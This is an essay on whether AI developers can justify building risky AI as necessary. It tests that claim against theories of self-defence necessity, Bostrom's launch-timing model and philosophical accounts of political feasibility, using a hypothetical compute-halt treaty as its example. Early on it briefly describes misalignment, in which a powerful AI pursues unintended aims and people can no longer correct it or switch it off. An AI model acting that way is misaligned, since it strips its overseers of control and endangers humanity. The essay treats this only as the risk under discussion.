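# Political feasibility and the claim that building risky AI is necessary

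## The claim that building risky AI is necessary

The necessity claim about advanced AI is that it is permissible to build a technology that could cause a catastrophe, because no less risky alternative would serve the same end. AI companies, some of their employees and a few philosophers make this claim. It rests partly on the political judgement that nobody can get the world to stop or slow down, even though that would be safer. Political philosophers call this a judgement of feasibility, meaning roughly what a person or group could bring about, and they disagree over what "could" requires.

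The technologies at issue are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. The catastrophe that worries people most is misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues aims its makers did not intend, people can no longer correct it or switch it off, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of such dangers, quotes a statement signed by hundreds of AI experts that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Some philosophers doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the leading arguments that it does. If that challenge succeeds, building AI carries much less risk, and there is less need to defend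 it as necessary.

The claim matters most when it comes from people who accept the danger. One of them is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to join the AI company Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that such technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and denied that its benefits currently justify that risk. In his view, the "only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, similarly describes the company's work as "a calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to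 others. Leaders of several AI companies have said more bluntly that nobody can stop AI. The argument also appears in academic writing. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that well-meaning developers should not hold back too much, because rich and less well-meaning ones will carry on "more or less unhindered". It compares their dilemma to that of the physicists who built the atomic bomb knowing that Nazi Germany wanted one.

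### The argument in numbered premises

Stripped down, the reasoning is this:

1. A grave harm threatens, or a great good is at stake.
2. Advanced AI would avert the harm or secure the good.
3. No less risky alternative that would do so is available.
4. So a developer may impose the risk that comes with building advanced AI.

The word "available" makes premise 3 a claim about feasibility. In Anthropic's version, the threatening harm is powerful AI in the hands of someone careless. A worldwide halt that held would remove that harm more surely than one more careful competitor could. Carlsmith agrees that there is "a clear solution to this problem in principle", namely coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Because a halt would serve the end if it happened, a defender of premise 3 has to argue that nobody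 in the relevant position can choose it. The premise is false without the word "available", so its truth depends on what makes an alternative available, and to whom.

Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with what we know now. He denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own in the world as it is, though he says a time may come when it should. He also wants Anthropic to support the right sort of halt, even though no single company can bring one about today.

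Which alternatives are relevant also depends on the end named in premise 1. If the end is to keep careless rivals from building AGI first, the obvious alternative is a halt by agreement, and better medicine is irrelevant. If the end is to cure diseases that kill people now, a permanent halt does not help, but a slowdown or medical research without AGI might. Someone who switches ends partway through the argument can make every alternative look useless, rejecting the halt because it cures nobody and the medical research because it stops no rival.

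### Necessity and proportionality

Philosophers have worked out what "necessary" requires mainly in the ethics of self-defence. Suppose a man with a knife advances on a woman who has a gun in her bag and an open door behind her. She could walk away and lock the door at no risk to herself or anyone else. If she shoots him instead, she cannot claim that it was necessary.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, gives four conditions that philosophers generally place on justified self-defence. The defender must face an unjustified threat. There must be some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the target's. The force must be proportionate, meaning that the threat is grave enough to warrant that much harm. And the force must be necessary to avert the threat. One of Lazar's examples separates the last two conditions neatly. A defender can stop a murderous attacker either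 by killing her or by breaking her leg. Killing is proportionate to a threat to life, but it is unnecessary, because the broken leg would do. (The woman with the open door fails both tests on Lazar's accounting, which treats a threat that one can avoid without harm to anybody as no threat at all.)

Options rarely work equally well, though, and the everyday idea of necessity doesn't cover cases where they don't. Suppose disarming the attacker would break her rib and has a 0.5 chance of success, while shooting her dead has a 0.9 chance. A rule that always demanded the least harmful option that might work would require disarming her even if the chance of success were 0.1. A rule that always allowed the most effective proportionate option would permit killing her for an extra 0.05 chance of success. Lazar rejects both rules and compares the differences between options. Each option can be written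 as a pair of numbers, the risk of harm inflicted and the risk of harm averted, weighted by how much each harm matters morally. The more harmful option is necessary only if the extra harm it inflicts is no greater than the extra harm it averts. If the options are (10, 10) and (15, 14), the second inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more, so one unit is superfluous and the option is not necessary.

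This bears directly on premise 3. A treaty with a one-in-five chance of holding still belongs in the comparison, even though it would probably fail. The danger it would spare everyone counts against any extra protection from building the technology.

Lazar also judges necessity by the evidence that a reasonable person in the defender's place would have. Someone who shoots an attacker meets the condition even if a hidden button they didn't know about would have raised an impenetrable barrier. Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available, but a developer that has never tried to find out whether its rivals would stop is hardly in the same position. Evidence can also become outdated. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no prospect of an atomic bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued.

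Necessity and proportionality also have different baselines. Necessity compares only the options the defender has, while proportionality compares each option with doing no harm, even if that is impossible. In one of Lazar's cases, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a defender who is standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot down, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is necessary because the only other option is worse, but it is still disproportionate because a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar concludes that the defender should lift his foot as the lesser evil, but cannot call it justified self-defence.

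A developer who shows that every safer course is infeasible has answered the objection that there was something better to do, but has not shown that the risk is proportionate to the benefits. Carlsmith's position looks most like a lesser-evil argument, in which the benefits do not justify the risk and only the prospect of someone else imposing it anyway could justify it.

The self-defence model is too favourable to AI developers in one respect. In self-defence, the person harmed is normally the attacker, whose interests count for less. Most of the people whom AI endangers threaten nobody. Lazar gives bystanders' interests extra weight, so harming them could be justified only as a lesser evil, when the harm is very slight and the threat very serious. A small chance of extinction for everyone is not a slight harm. But these people also stand to gain if AI goes well, which makes them in some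 ways more like patients than bystanders.

### Deaths that AI might prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Some warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody does. He counts only the interests of people now alive, a stance philosophers call person-affecting.

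His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People have on average 40 years left if it is never launched. With the medicine superintelligence might bring, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, this limit would fall to about 33%.

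The 97% is less alarming, and less useful, than it sounds. A patient who can have the operation today or never will accept a terrible surgeon. Bostrom goes on to add the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which that risk decays. The best delay, in years, is then

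t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best delay comes to a little over nine years, by which time the risk is under 19%. Launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years, against 40 for never launching, but waiting would give them about 910. An immediate launch that looks splendid beside "never" is a bad choice beside "later". With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and at 5% it is nothing. In more elaborate versions Bostrom often finds it best to move fast until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system.

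All of this assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. Under the heading "Theory of second best", Bostrom points out that nobody fully controls the timing, that the ideal date may not be achievable, and that the methods for achieving it may carry a serious risk of making matters worse. For these reasons, he says, the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The nine-year wait is better than an immediate launch only if somebody can get the world to wait.

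The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* (2026) he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's surgery metaphor in support of acceleration, whatever its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, only as one component of a more plausible view. That concession is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use his numbers in premise 1, because once future generations count, even very long delays can be worth a small reduction in extinction risk, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003.

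Calculations of this kind predate the paper. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger from AI against the other dangers it might remove, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen made a much cruder version of the calculation in his 2023 manifesto, quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", but left out any deaths that haste might cause.

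### What premise 3 has to exclude

Anyone who says that there is no alternative has to deal with at least these:

- A halt by one developer, which stops at some level of capability whatever its competitors do. Bostrom finds a temporary form relatively attractive, in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions and resumes when a rival catches up. He adds that present leads amount to a few months.
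- A halt by agreement, among companies or among states. It need not be permanent or cover everything. Bostrom mentions a deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.
- A slowdown, in which developers continue but deliberately go more slowly than they could.
- Narrower AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, that lack the general ability to plan and act on their own.
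- Protection without advanced AI, such as ordinary medical research or better defences against pandemics.

Ruling out the alternatives to building risky AI one at a time is not enough, because they can be combined. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then result in no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. A delay that seems too long by itself may be acceptable when combined with a medical advance, which narrower AI might help produce.

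### Impossible, unlikely, costly, undesirable

People who reject the alternatives to building risky AI often conflate four complaints. One is that the alternative is impossible. For example, someone may say that nothing anyone could do would bring about an international ban on developing more capable AI. If that is true, the ban is not an option to compare with building risky AI.

Calling the ban unlikely is a much weaker claim than calling it impossible. The United States and China distrust each other, and either might refuse to sign or might cheat. An unlikely ban is still an option to weigh against the others. Its low odds count against it, just as the 0.5 probability counted against disarming the attacker, but the choice also depends on how bad the other options are.

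The ban may also do harm, such as bringing on a recession or delaying cures. It would still be an option, but it matters who would be harmed. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment has a far more serious complaint than a shareholder who earns less.

Finally, the ban may be undesirable. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause would require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a pause meant to be brief might become permanent. These serious objections concern what would happen if the ban succeeded. He also notes that parties could cheat and research could move to less cooperative states, which are reasons to expect a ban to fail. A critic can give some weight to both worries, but cannot consistently warn that a ban might last forever and maintain that a lasting ban is impossible.

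## What it means to call something feasible

Critics of a ban on advanced AI may call it impossible, unlikely or too burdensome, and philosophers have proposed a definition of feasibility based on each of these objections. They mostly agree that nobody needs to consider doing something infeasible, but they disagree about when something is infeasible.

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Two rival states own nearly all the computing power that can train the most capable AI. A proposed treaty would bar both for five years from training any system with more than a set amount of computation, and inspectors would visit the large data centres. Neither government intends to sign. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both will seriously attempt the halt and, if they do, a 70% chance that it would last the five years. The halt would slow both economies and delay some new medicines while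 it was in force.

### Achievable without undue cost

On a cost-based account, an option is feasible for someone who can achieve it without undue cost. Nicholas Southwood (2018), in *The feasibility issue*, distinguishes two versions. Juha Räikkä and Allen Buchanan ask whether the objective costs are disproportionate, counting consequences that really are bad, morally or for the agent. David Miller counts subjective costs, so an option is infeasible for people who would have to act against their fundamental values to achieve it. Both versions fit common usage, since someone who says that open borders aren't feasible for the United States often means that the costs would be too high.

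On the objective version, the treaty's feasibility depends on how dangerous AI is. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will probably think the treaty is worth five years of slower growth. Someone who puts it at one in a million will think that absurd and will have to call the treaty infeasible, even if the two agree about everything either government would do. On Miller's version, feasibility might depend on whether admitting foreign inspectors conflicts with a deep conviction about sovereignty.

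Southwood objects that cost and feasibility are different questions. A very costly option may still need considering, because the others may be costlier or unattainable. The definition also relies on the word "achievable", which itself needs explaining in terms of probability or possibility. He and Matthew Lindauer also found that people's reluctance to call a costly option feasible can disappear once someone states the costs openly, which suggests that cost is not part of what "feasible" means.

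A cost-based definition of feasibility would help a defender of the necessity claim, because a developer could call the treaty infeasible for slowing growth without weighing that loss against the danger from the AI that the treaty would prevent. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, David Wiens (2014) keeps moral judgements out of feasibility so that people can see whether an argument relies on a moral judgement or a claim about feasibility. If a country could become more equal only by authoritarian means, he says, greater equality may be feasible there but not desirable.

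### Likely, or likely if someone tries

The simplest account based on probability is that people can feasibly do whatever they are likely enough to do. It is attractive because it excludes actions that are possible only in the sense that no law of logic or nature rules them out. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, imagine someone with no medical knowledge attempting brain surgery. His hands could make exactly the right movements, but nobody would call the operation feasible for him, and the tiny odds seem to explain why.

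The problem with this account is that people are very unlikely to do many things they could easily do. Australia will almost certainly not invade the tiny Pacific state of Tuvalu. You will almost certainly not dance like a chicken in front of your boss, an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, so it would be strange to tell his daughter that his attendance was infeasible. The treaty's overall chance is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%, so it is infeasible on this account. But its chance is low mostly because the governments are reluctant, and a government should not be able to make a treaty infeasible just by not wanting it.

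Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. The father would get to the game if he tried. In an example from Southwood's later survey, the Australian government would succeed if it tried to resettle refugees in Australia instead of offshore, but it could not eliminate recreational drugs however hard it tried. The treaty has a 70% chance if both governments try, so it now counts as feasible.

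It matters a good deal who does the trying. If only one government tries, the other's reluctance is one of the circumstances it has to deal with. Suppose a serious approach by one would bring the other to the table one time in five. The first government's chance of getting a treaty that lasts is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, which most people would hesitate to call a reasonable probability. The treaty can be feasible for the pair and infeasible for either government alone. Brennan and Southwood warn that "we" can shift its reference partway through an argument. A minister who says "we can't get a treaty" may mean the ministry, the country or both countries. (Whether two states together can have duties is a separate problem about groups.)

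Guillery points out in *The Concept of Feasibility* that the word "try" also needs care. If trying means making whatever movements would in fact work, then brain surgery is feasible even for someone who knows nothing about it. If trying means setting out to do what one believes will work, then writing a book review counts as infeasible for a reviewer who would start it, get distracted and give up, which excuses the reviewer too easily. The same problem arises with governments that would sign a treaty and then lose interest in enforcing it.

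The best-known counterexample involves someone who cannot try. Southwood supposes that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning off a beach where the water contains harmless jellyfish. Phelps would easily save the person if he went in, but he has no prospect of overcoming the phobia. On the conditional account, the rescue is feasible for him. Many people find this hard to believe, though Estlund and Holly Lawford-Smith, who developed the account further, are more willing to accept it.

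A defender of the conditional analysis can reply that Phelps is able to save the swimmer and just can't bring himself to do it. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this reply fails. One version of the distinction accounts for phobias but leaves the analysis open to obvious cases in which people have an ability although the conditional is false of them, while another avoids those cases but doesn't account for phobias. Wolfgang Schwarz is unsure that an extreme phobia is a lack of ability, since it may instead be an aversion so strong that no incentive can override it.

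Zofia Stemplowska uses incentives to separate Phelps from the lazy father. On her account, an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would get the agent to try, and the agent would then be likely to succeed. A large enough prize would get the father out of bed. The treaty does well on this test, because conclusive evidence that the next AI system would escape control might get both governments to try. The incentive only has to be conceivable, even if nobody can supply it. Guillery objects that a person may be so set on a project that no incentive would shift them, even though they could easily do otherwise if they wanted. A government determined to win an AI race might be like that, and it would be odd if its determination alone made the treaty infeasible.

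### Reachable from present resources

Wiens builds on the economic idea of a "production possibility frontier", which marks the largest combinations of goods that an economy can produce from its limited labour, machinery and raw material. Wiens widens the inputs to include technology, institutions and motivation, and the outputs to include social and political states of affairs, such as a new kind of legislature or a lower level of ethnic violence. The feasibility frontier is the outer limit of what people can bring about with all these resources.

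The stock of resources can change. A government can spend money on better institutions, or use its institutions to encourage more cooperative attitudes. Wiens calls a stock attainable if such conversions and investments could produce it from the present one. A state of affairs is feasible only if some attainable stock would enable people to realise it. To make this exact, he describes each possible world w at a time t by four things:

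w_t = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here r is the stock of resources, v the processes that convert one kind of resource into another, c the causal processes by which people use resources to bring things about, and s the social and political state of affairs. An outcome is feasible by a given date only if it comes about by then in some world consistent with the actual r, v, c and s at the time of judging.

All the requirements have to be met together. In Wiens's illustration, an outcome requires 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. People might be able to reach any one of these amounts but not all four at once, because resources used for one can't be used for another. The treaty could fail this way. Giving inspectors free access to data centres would assure each government that the other wasn't cheating, but the freer the access, the harder it may be to win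 support for the treaty at home.

Including motivation departs from the conditional account, which assumes that the agent tries. Part of Wiens's reason is how people use the word. In 2012 Nigeria's president, Goodluck Jonathan, said it was not feasible to start a continental free trade regime in 2017 because conditions in Africa would not be right. He did not mean that it would break the laws of nature. Wiens puts beyond the frontier only what people are incapable of choosing, not everything they refuse to do. The father's trip to the hockey game therefore stays feasible, while Phelps's rescue probably does not.

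Wiens observes that even well-meaning agents can lack the motivation to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do the same. He thinks this probably happened when economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. The two governments in the example may be in that position today, but they could change it by developing inspection methods they both trust. If that takes three years, the treaty may be infeasible next year and feasible in five years.

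Winning ten lotteries in a single day is consistent with the resources of anyone who can afford ten tickets, but it is plainly not feasible. Wiens accepts this counterexample and offers his definition only as a necessary condition. Southwood and Wiens (2016), in *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"*, argue that achieving something does not prove that it was feasible, because people sometimes succeed by fluke. They are replying to a popular argument that proposals which seem infeasible now may turn out to be feasible, because the abolition of slavery and votes for women once seemed infeasible and both happened. Someone who defends the treaty by pointing to a past agreement that sceptics had thought infeasible would also have to show that the agreement didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

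Guillery raises the different problem of how many conversions to allow. Suppose a policy needs more money, and the money depends on an easy change in public opinion. If only one conversion counts, the policy is infeasible, which seems arbitrary. If any number count, very little is infeasible. For example, some series of changes could surely give the United Kingdom a proportional electoral system, but in a reasonable sense that still isn't feasible. Wiens himself doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. That is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain, either way, about whether the treaty lies inside it.

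### Worth deliberating about

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood (2022) rejects the conditional account he had helped to invent. He argues that people use feasibility claims to settle which actions are fit to deliberate about. Suppose a man recovering from an injury wonders whether to take up surfing again. The danger is a reason against it, and his enjoyment is a reason for it. If surfing is infeasible for him, he has nothing to decide, so its infeasibility isn't one more reason to weigh against it.

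Southwood compares a person's deliberative jurisdiction to a state's legal jurisdiction. Australia can make laws about moped riders in Australia, even foolish ones, but it has no power to make skateboarders in New Zealand wear helmets. Similarly, an action is outside a person's deliberative jurisdiction if an insurmountable obstacle prevents them from doing it, deciding to do it, or succeeding because of that decision. This deals with the earlier counterexamples, since Phelps cannot decide to go into the water and nobody wins ten lotteries by deciding to. A ruinously expensive option is still within the jurisdiction of anyone who could choose it and carry it out, even if they would be wrong to.

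Whether the treaty is feasible depends on what kind of refusal the governments are making. Southwood discusses agreements that the parties could easily carry out if they could reach them, such as the United States and China settling their dispute over the South China Sea. He says that if a disagreement is intractable, the parties have no prospect of a joint decision, so joint deliberation is out of place. If the governments' disagreement is of this kind, the treaty is infeasible, even though it would have a 70% chance of success if both tried. If they are only refusing for now and might change their minds, it is feasible.

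Whether something is feasible depends on the facts, and reasonable people can get the facts wrong. In one of Southwood's cases, rescuers deliberate about how to save ten miners whom they reasonably believe to be alive, but all ten are dead. The rescuers are rational, but saving the miners is not a fit object of deliberation, because no decision could achieve it. Two governments could make the opposite mistake by reasonably believing that they will never agree when in fact they could.

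Southwood concedes that his account leaves many questions open, including whether possibility, probability or something else makes an action fit to deliberate about. He also allows that the required chance of success may vary with the stakes. He doesn't say how, but plausibly an action that is unlikely to succeed deserves more attention when the likely alternative is a catastrophe.

### One word with several uses

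Guillery thinks it is a mistake to look for a single meaning of "feasible". If someone asks whether participatory democracy is feasible, a sensible reply is "holding fixed what?" It probably isn't feasible if people's preferences and the parliamentary system stay as they are, but it may be if those can change and only deep facts about human nature stay the same.

On Guillery's definition, an outcome is feasible for an agent if, given the facts we choose to hold fixed, the agent could bring it about safely and competently through intentional action. "Safely" means that the agent would also have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and "competently" means that the success owes enough to the agent's skill. In one of Guillery's cases, a wall separates Ella, a good darts player, from the dartboard, and the rocks she could stand on are too heavy to move. A landslide might push one into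 place, and she could then hit the bullseye through skill. Hitting it still isn't feasible for her, because she could easily have had no chance to throw.

Different moral questions may require holding different facts fixed. Guillery imagines a small party that wants participatory democracy and has a few seats in parliament. If present opinions and party strengths rule out a majority, the party plausibly has no duty to try to assemble one. Those facts don't rule out a duty to work on public opinion, because public opinion is what the party would be trying to change. In the treaty example, the governments' present policies might excuse a foreign ministry from working on the final text this year, but they would not excuse it from paying for research on inspections. Guillery gives no general rule for choosing which facts to hold fixed, so people can still disagree about whether to take the governments'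 hostility as given.

Brian Carey's *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (2025) classifies feasibility claims by their purpose. One purpose is to decide which proposals deserve deliberation, as Southwood says. Another is to allocate blame, and a conditional account suits this better because not feeling like trying is usually no excuse. People also use feasibility claims to predict what will happen, so they can direct limited effort well. For this they need the plain probability that other philosophers reject, which includes the probability that anyone will try. They may also be comparing a proposal with something similar that has worked before.

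In Carey's example, activists want to abolish capital punishment, and have good evidence that voters care more about the cost of executions than about human dignity. The voters could feasibly vote for abolition out of respect for human dignity, and may deserve blame if they don't, but the activists can't feasibly make them do so and would be irresponsible to plan as if they could. Similarly, citizens could blame both governments for not concluding a treaty that would probably have worked, while a campaign group with money for one year reasonably gave the treaty a 3.5% chance of being concluded and worked on something else. People looking for a precedent might instead ask how closely inspecting data centres resembles inspecting missile sites under Cold War arms treaties.

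Southwood had already considered and rejected this kind of pluralism. He says people often blame someone for failing to do what was infeasible at the time, for instance when that person had carelessly made it infeasible. Carey replies that there was usually an earlier time when the person could feasibly have acted differently, and that the blame depends on that. The reply is persuasive, and it means that a claim about feasibility must specify a time. Southwood's account also applies only to drawing up a list of options, but Carey points out that people still use feasibility afterwards, when they choose the more likely of two good options.

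### Saying "infeasible" without saying in which sense

Carey thinks it is well worth keeping all these kinds of judgement, even if one must then specify which kind one is making. Suppose the head of an AI company tells a legislature that a treaty is infeasible and the company must therefore carry on. If this is a prediction, it may be accurate, but the two governments could still conclude the treaty if they tried, so it remains an option. If the executive means that the treaty's drawbacks would be too great, the legislators need to know how those drawbacks compare with the risk from AI. If the executive means that nothing the company does could produce a treaty, that may be true, but it doesn't show what the legislators could do themselves.

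The argument fails if the executive supports the claim in one sense of "infeasible" and then uses it in another. Hostile speeches and failed negotiations are good evidence that a treaty is unlikely, but ruling it out requires evidence that it cannot be reached from present resources, or that nobody can overcome the obstacles to a joint decision. To find out which sense the executive means, legislators can ask for whom the treaty is infeasible, by what date, and which facts the executive assumes will stay the same.

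The vagueness can also do lasting damage. Southwood notes that mistaken judgements of infeasibility are especially likely to persist, because people don't deliberate about what they believe they can't do. If both governments have decided that the treaty cannot happen, neither has much reason to fund the inspection research that might prove them wrong.

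## Hard and soft constraints

*Political Feasibility* (2012), by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, bases a theory of feasibility on the difference between hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint makes an outcome impossible for an agent, permanently or for a period, while a soft constraint makes success less likely without ruling it out. If a treaty between two governments to halt AI development depends on an inspection device that nobody has invented, it faces a hard constraint until someone invents the device. A president's dislike of the treaty is a soft constraint. On this theory, a halt that faces only soft constraints may be unlikely but is still possible, so it belongs in the comparison with building risky AI.

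### Two formulas

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, starts from the plain idea that an outcome is feasible if someone can bring it about, and tightens it in steps. The "someone" has to be an agent, either a person or a group with a procedure for deciding together. If the grapes in a vineyard will soon rot, a fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do could bring them all in, but a lone picker could not, however hard she worked. The agent also needs an action that might work and that it can take by the relevant date. This gives a yes-or-no test, which she calls binary feasibility:

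BF(O) if and only if ∃A: P(O | A) > 0

In words, an outcome O is feasible if some agent has an action A that gives O a probability above zero.

Nearly everything passes. If people assign zero only to what they are certain cannot happen, even the lone picker keeps a sliver of a chance. Lawford-Smith accepts this. She thinks nobody should give up on a very good outcome without being fairly sure that it is out of reach, so the test has to be lenient, and a lenient test rules out little. She concludes that a purely binary notion is "all but useless in politics" and gives most of the work to scalar feasibility, which comes in degrees:

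SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here max A is the action that gives the outcome its best chance. How easily someone could break a window depends on what would happen if they threw a brick at it, not if they stared at it. A company that says "if we stopped, nobody else would" has assessed only one of its actions. It could also offer to stop if its rivals do, or pay for research on inspections, and the outcome's scalar feasibility depends on whichever action would work best.

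Scalar feasibility doesn't account for how much effort or money an action takes. In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, Brett could try to save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera. This would be hard, because it would take all his time and money, but that doesn't make it less feasible. Putting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly under half. Like Brennan and Southwood's account, the formula assumes that the agent tries, so other people's reluctance lowers the figure but the agent's own does not. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate, but barely feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would have to let them out. This is why the five-year treaty in the earlier example had a 70% chance for the two governments together but only 14% for one of them alone.

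Lawford-Smith also distinguishes what is feasible *for* someone to do from what it is feasible *that* they do. Jonathan may run ten kilometres because Stephanie threatens to spike his vegan meals with dairy. It is then feasible that he runs, because she can get him to, whatever he would have done without the threat. Similarly, a halt can be feasible because a legislature can bring it about, even if no company could.

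Lawford-Smith also requires that the outcome be reasonably stable. Wiens objects that a person can feasibly balance a spinning top on its point, even though a nudge will knock it over. This disagreement matters little if the outcome includes a duration, as Lawford-Smith suggests. "A halt" is vague, but people can at least argue about the probability of "a halt that lasts five years".

### Kinds of constraint

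Logic and the laws of nature bind everyone at all times. A theory under which every citizen would get more than the average income fails on logic alone. Political proposals rarely contain such errors, and leaving data centres idle is both logically and physically possible.

Other hard constraints are temporary. A builder may have reached the limit of their budget and workforce, even after borrowing what they can. Proposals to make the Sahara fertile with artificial rain clouds depend on technology and resources that may not exist yet. Such constraints also affect AI treaties. A treaty that relies on tamper-proof chips cannot work until somebody has made them.

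Some constraints bind one agent but not another. A person who speaks only one language cannot hold a conversation in another today, though their neighbour might be able to. A company cannot ratify a treaty or send inspectors into a foreign state's data centres, but a government can do both if its rival has agreed to let inspectors in.

The main soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural. Socialist reforms can win support in a capitalist country, but the existing economy and people's attachment to it make success less likely. Reforms that offend a society's religion meet more resistance and less compliance. For a halt to AI, the soft constraints include the rivalry between the United States and China, the money already invested in data centres, and lobbying by AI companies. These may be very strong, but none is a hard constraint.

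### Becoming able to do something later

Philosophers use the term "diachronic feasibility" for what an agent could become able to do through steps it can take now. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, for example, but she can become able to by enrolling in a class. Similarly, citizens who haven't registered to vote can't vote today, but it would be odd to call their voting infeasible if registering takes one online form.

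Without some limit, this idea counts too many outcomes as feasible. Every country could take steps now that would lead to a carbon-neutral world if all the others did the same. Lawford-Smith doesn't want to call carbon neutrality feasible on that basis, because it ignores the difficulty of getting everyone to act. She therefore specifies whose options are being assessed and treats everyone else's choices as part of the circumstances. This works well for scalar feasibility, since one country's best effort gives a carbon-neutral world only a small chance. But the binary test still counts carbon neutrality as feasible, because a small chance is above zero.

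People can also weaken soft constraints over time. Lawford-Smith considers a reform that clashes with people's religious beliefs. Reformers could force it through, or they could expand scientific education so that the beliefs gradually lose their hold. Gilabert and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argue that if a goal is out of reach now but people could bring it within reach, they may have a "dynamic" or "transitional" duty to do so. A government that can't get a verified halt this year might therefore have a duty to fund inspection research.

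Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, makes a similar point without relying on a special kind of duty. He distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible relative to present knowledge. Space flight was infeasible in 1900 only in the relative sense. If doctors have no vaccine for a disease, eradicating it is infeasible for now, but the good that eradication would do is a reason to spend money on finding a vaccine. He adds that this money can't then be spent on other good things. The same goes for inspection research, although its cost is probably small compared with what companies spend on AI.

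### Objections to the distinction

Wiens thinks it is a mistake to treat economic and institutional constraints as soft. Money, institutional capacity and goodwill are finite, so there are hard limits to what people can do with them, even if nobody can see exactly where those limits lie. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that a limit nobody can pass already counts as a hard constraint, and that a resource can be subject to both hard and soft constraints. The United States has the resources for a cheaper and fairer healthcare system, as Britain's and Switzerland's systems suggest. Some voters, politicians and interest groups oppose such a system, but persuasion or political bargains could overcome their opposition.

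The reply preserves the distinction between hard and soft constraints, but Wiens's point that the limits are hard to see is still a problem. Persuasion might reduce opposition to a treaty up to a point and then stop working, and negotiators may not know in advance where that point is. They therefore can't label the opposition "soft" and assume that enough effort will overcome it.

Silva also rejects Wiens's demand that people be able to meet all the requirements together. He would first assess each outcome on its own, and consider combinations only when deciding what to do overall. He can work out whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday, for example, without asking whether he could also make every other dish he likes. He adds that resources belong to particular agents. A group of volunteers may have to choose between campaigning for healthcare reform and campaigning for electoral reform,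 while a senator needs only to vote for the healthcare bill.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a feasible outcome must be compatible with every other good outcome. But Wiens's demand still applies to the parts of a single plan, such as a treaty's inspections and its support at home. Each part may be feasible separately but not together, just as a baker who can afford any one of a cake's ingredients may not be able to afford them all.

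Stemplowska objects that the binary test counts flukes as feasible, such as an amateur succeeding at open-heart surgery by luck. Silva answers that the theory is about intentional action, which requires know-how as well as physical ability. However, he leaves open whether the amateur cannot perform the operation at all or has a tiny chance, such as 0.001%. If there is a tiny chance, the operation passes the test as Lawford-Smith wrote it, and Stemplowska is right. This is a further reason to rely on the scalar figure, which would be close to zero either way.

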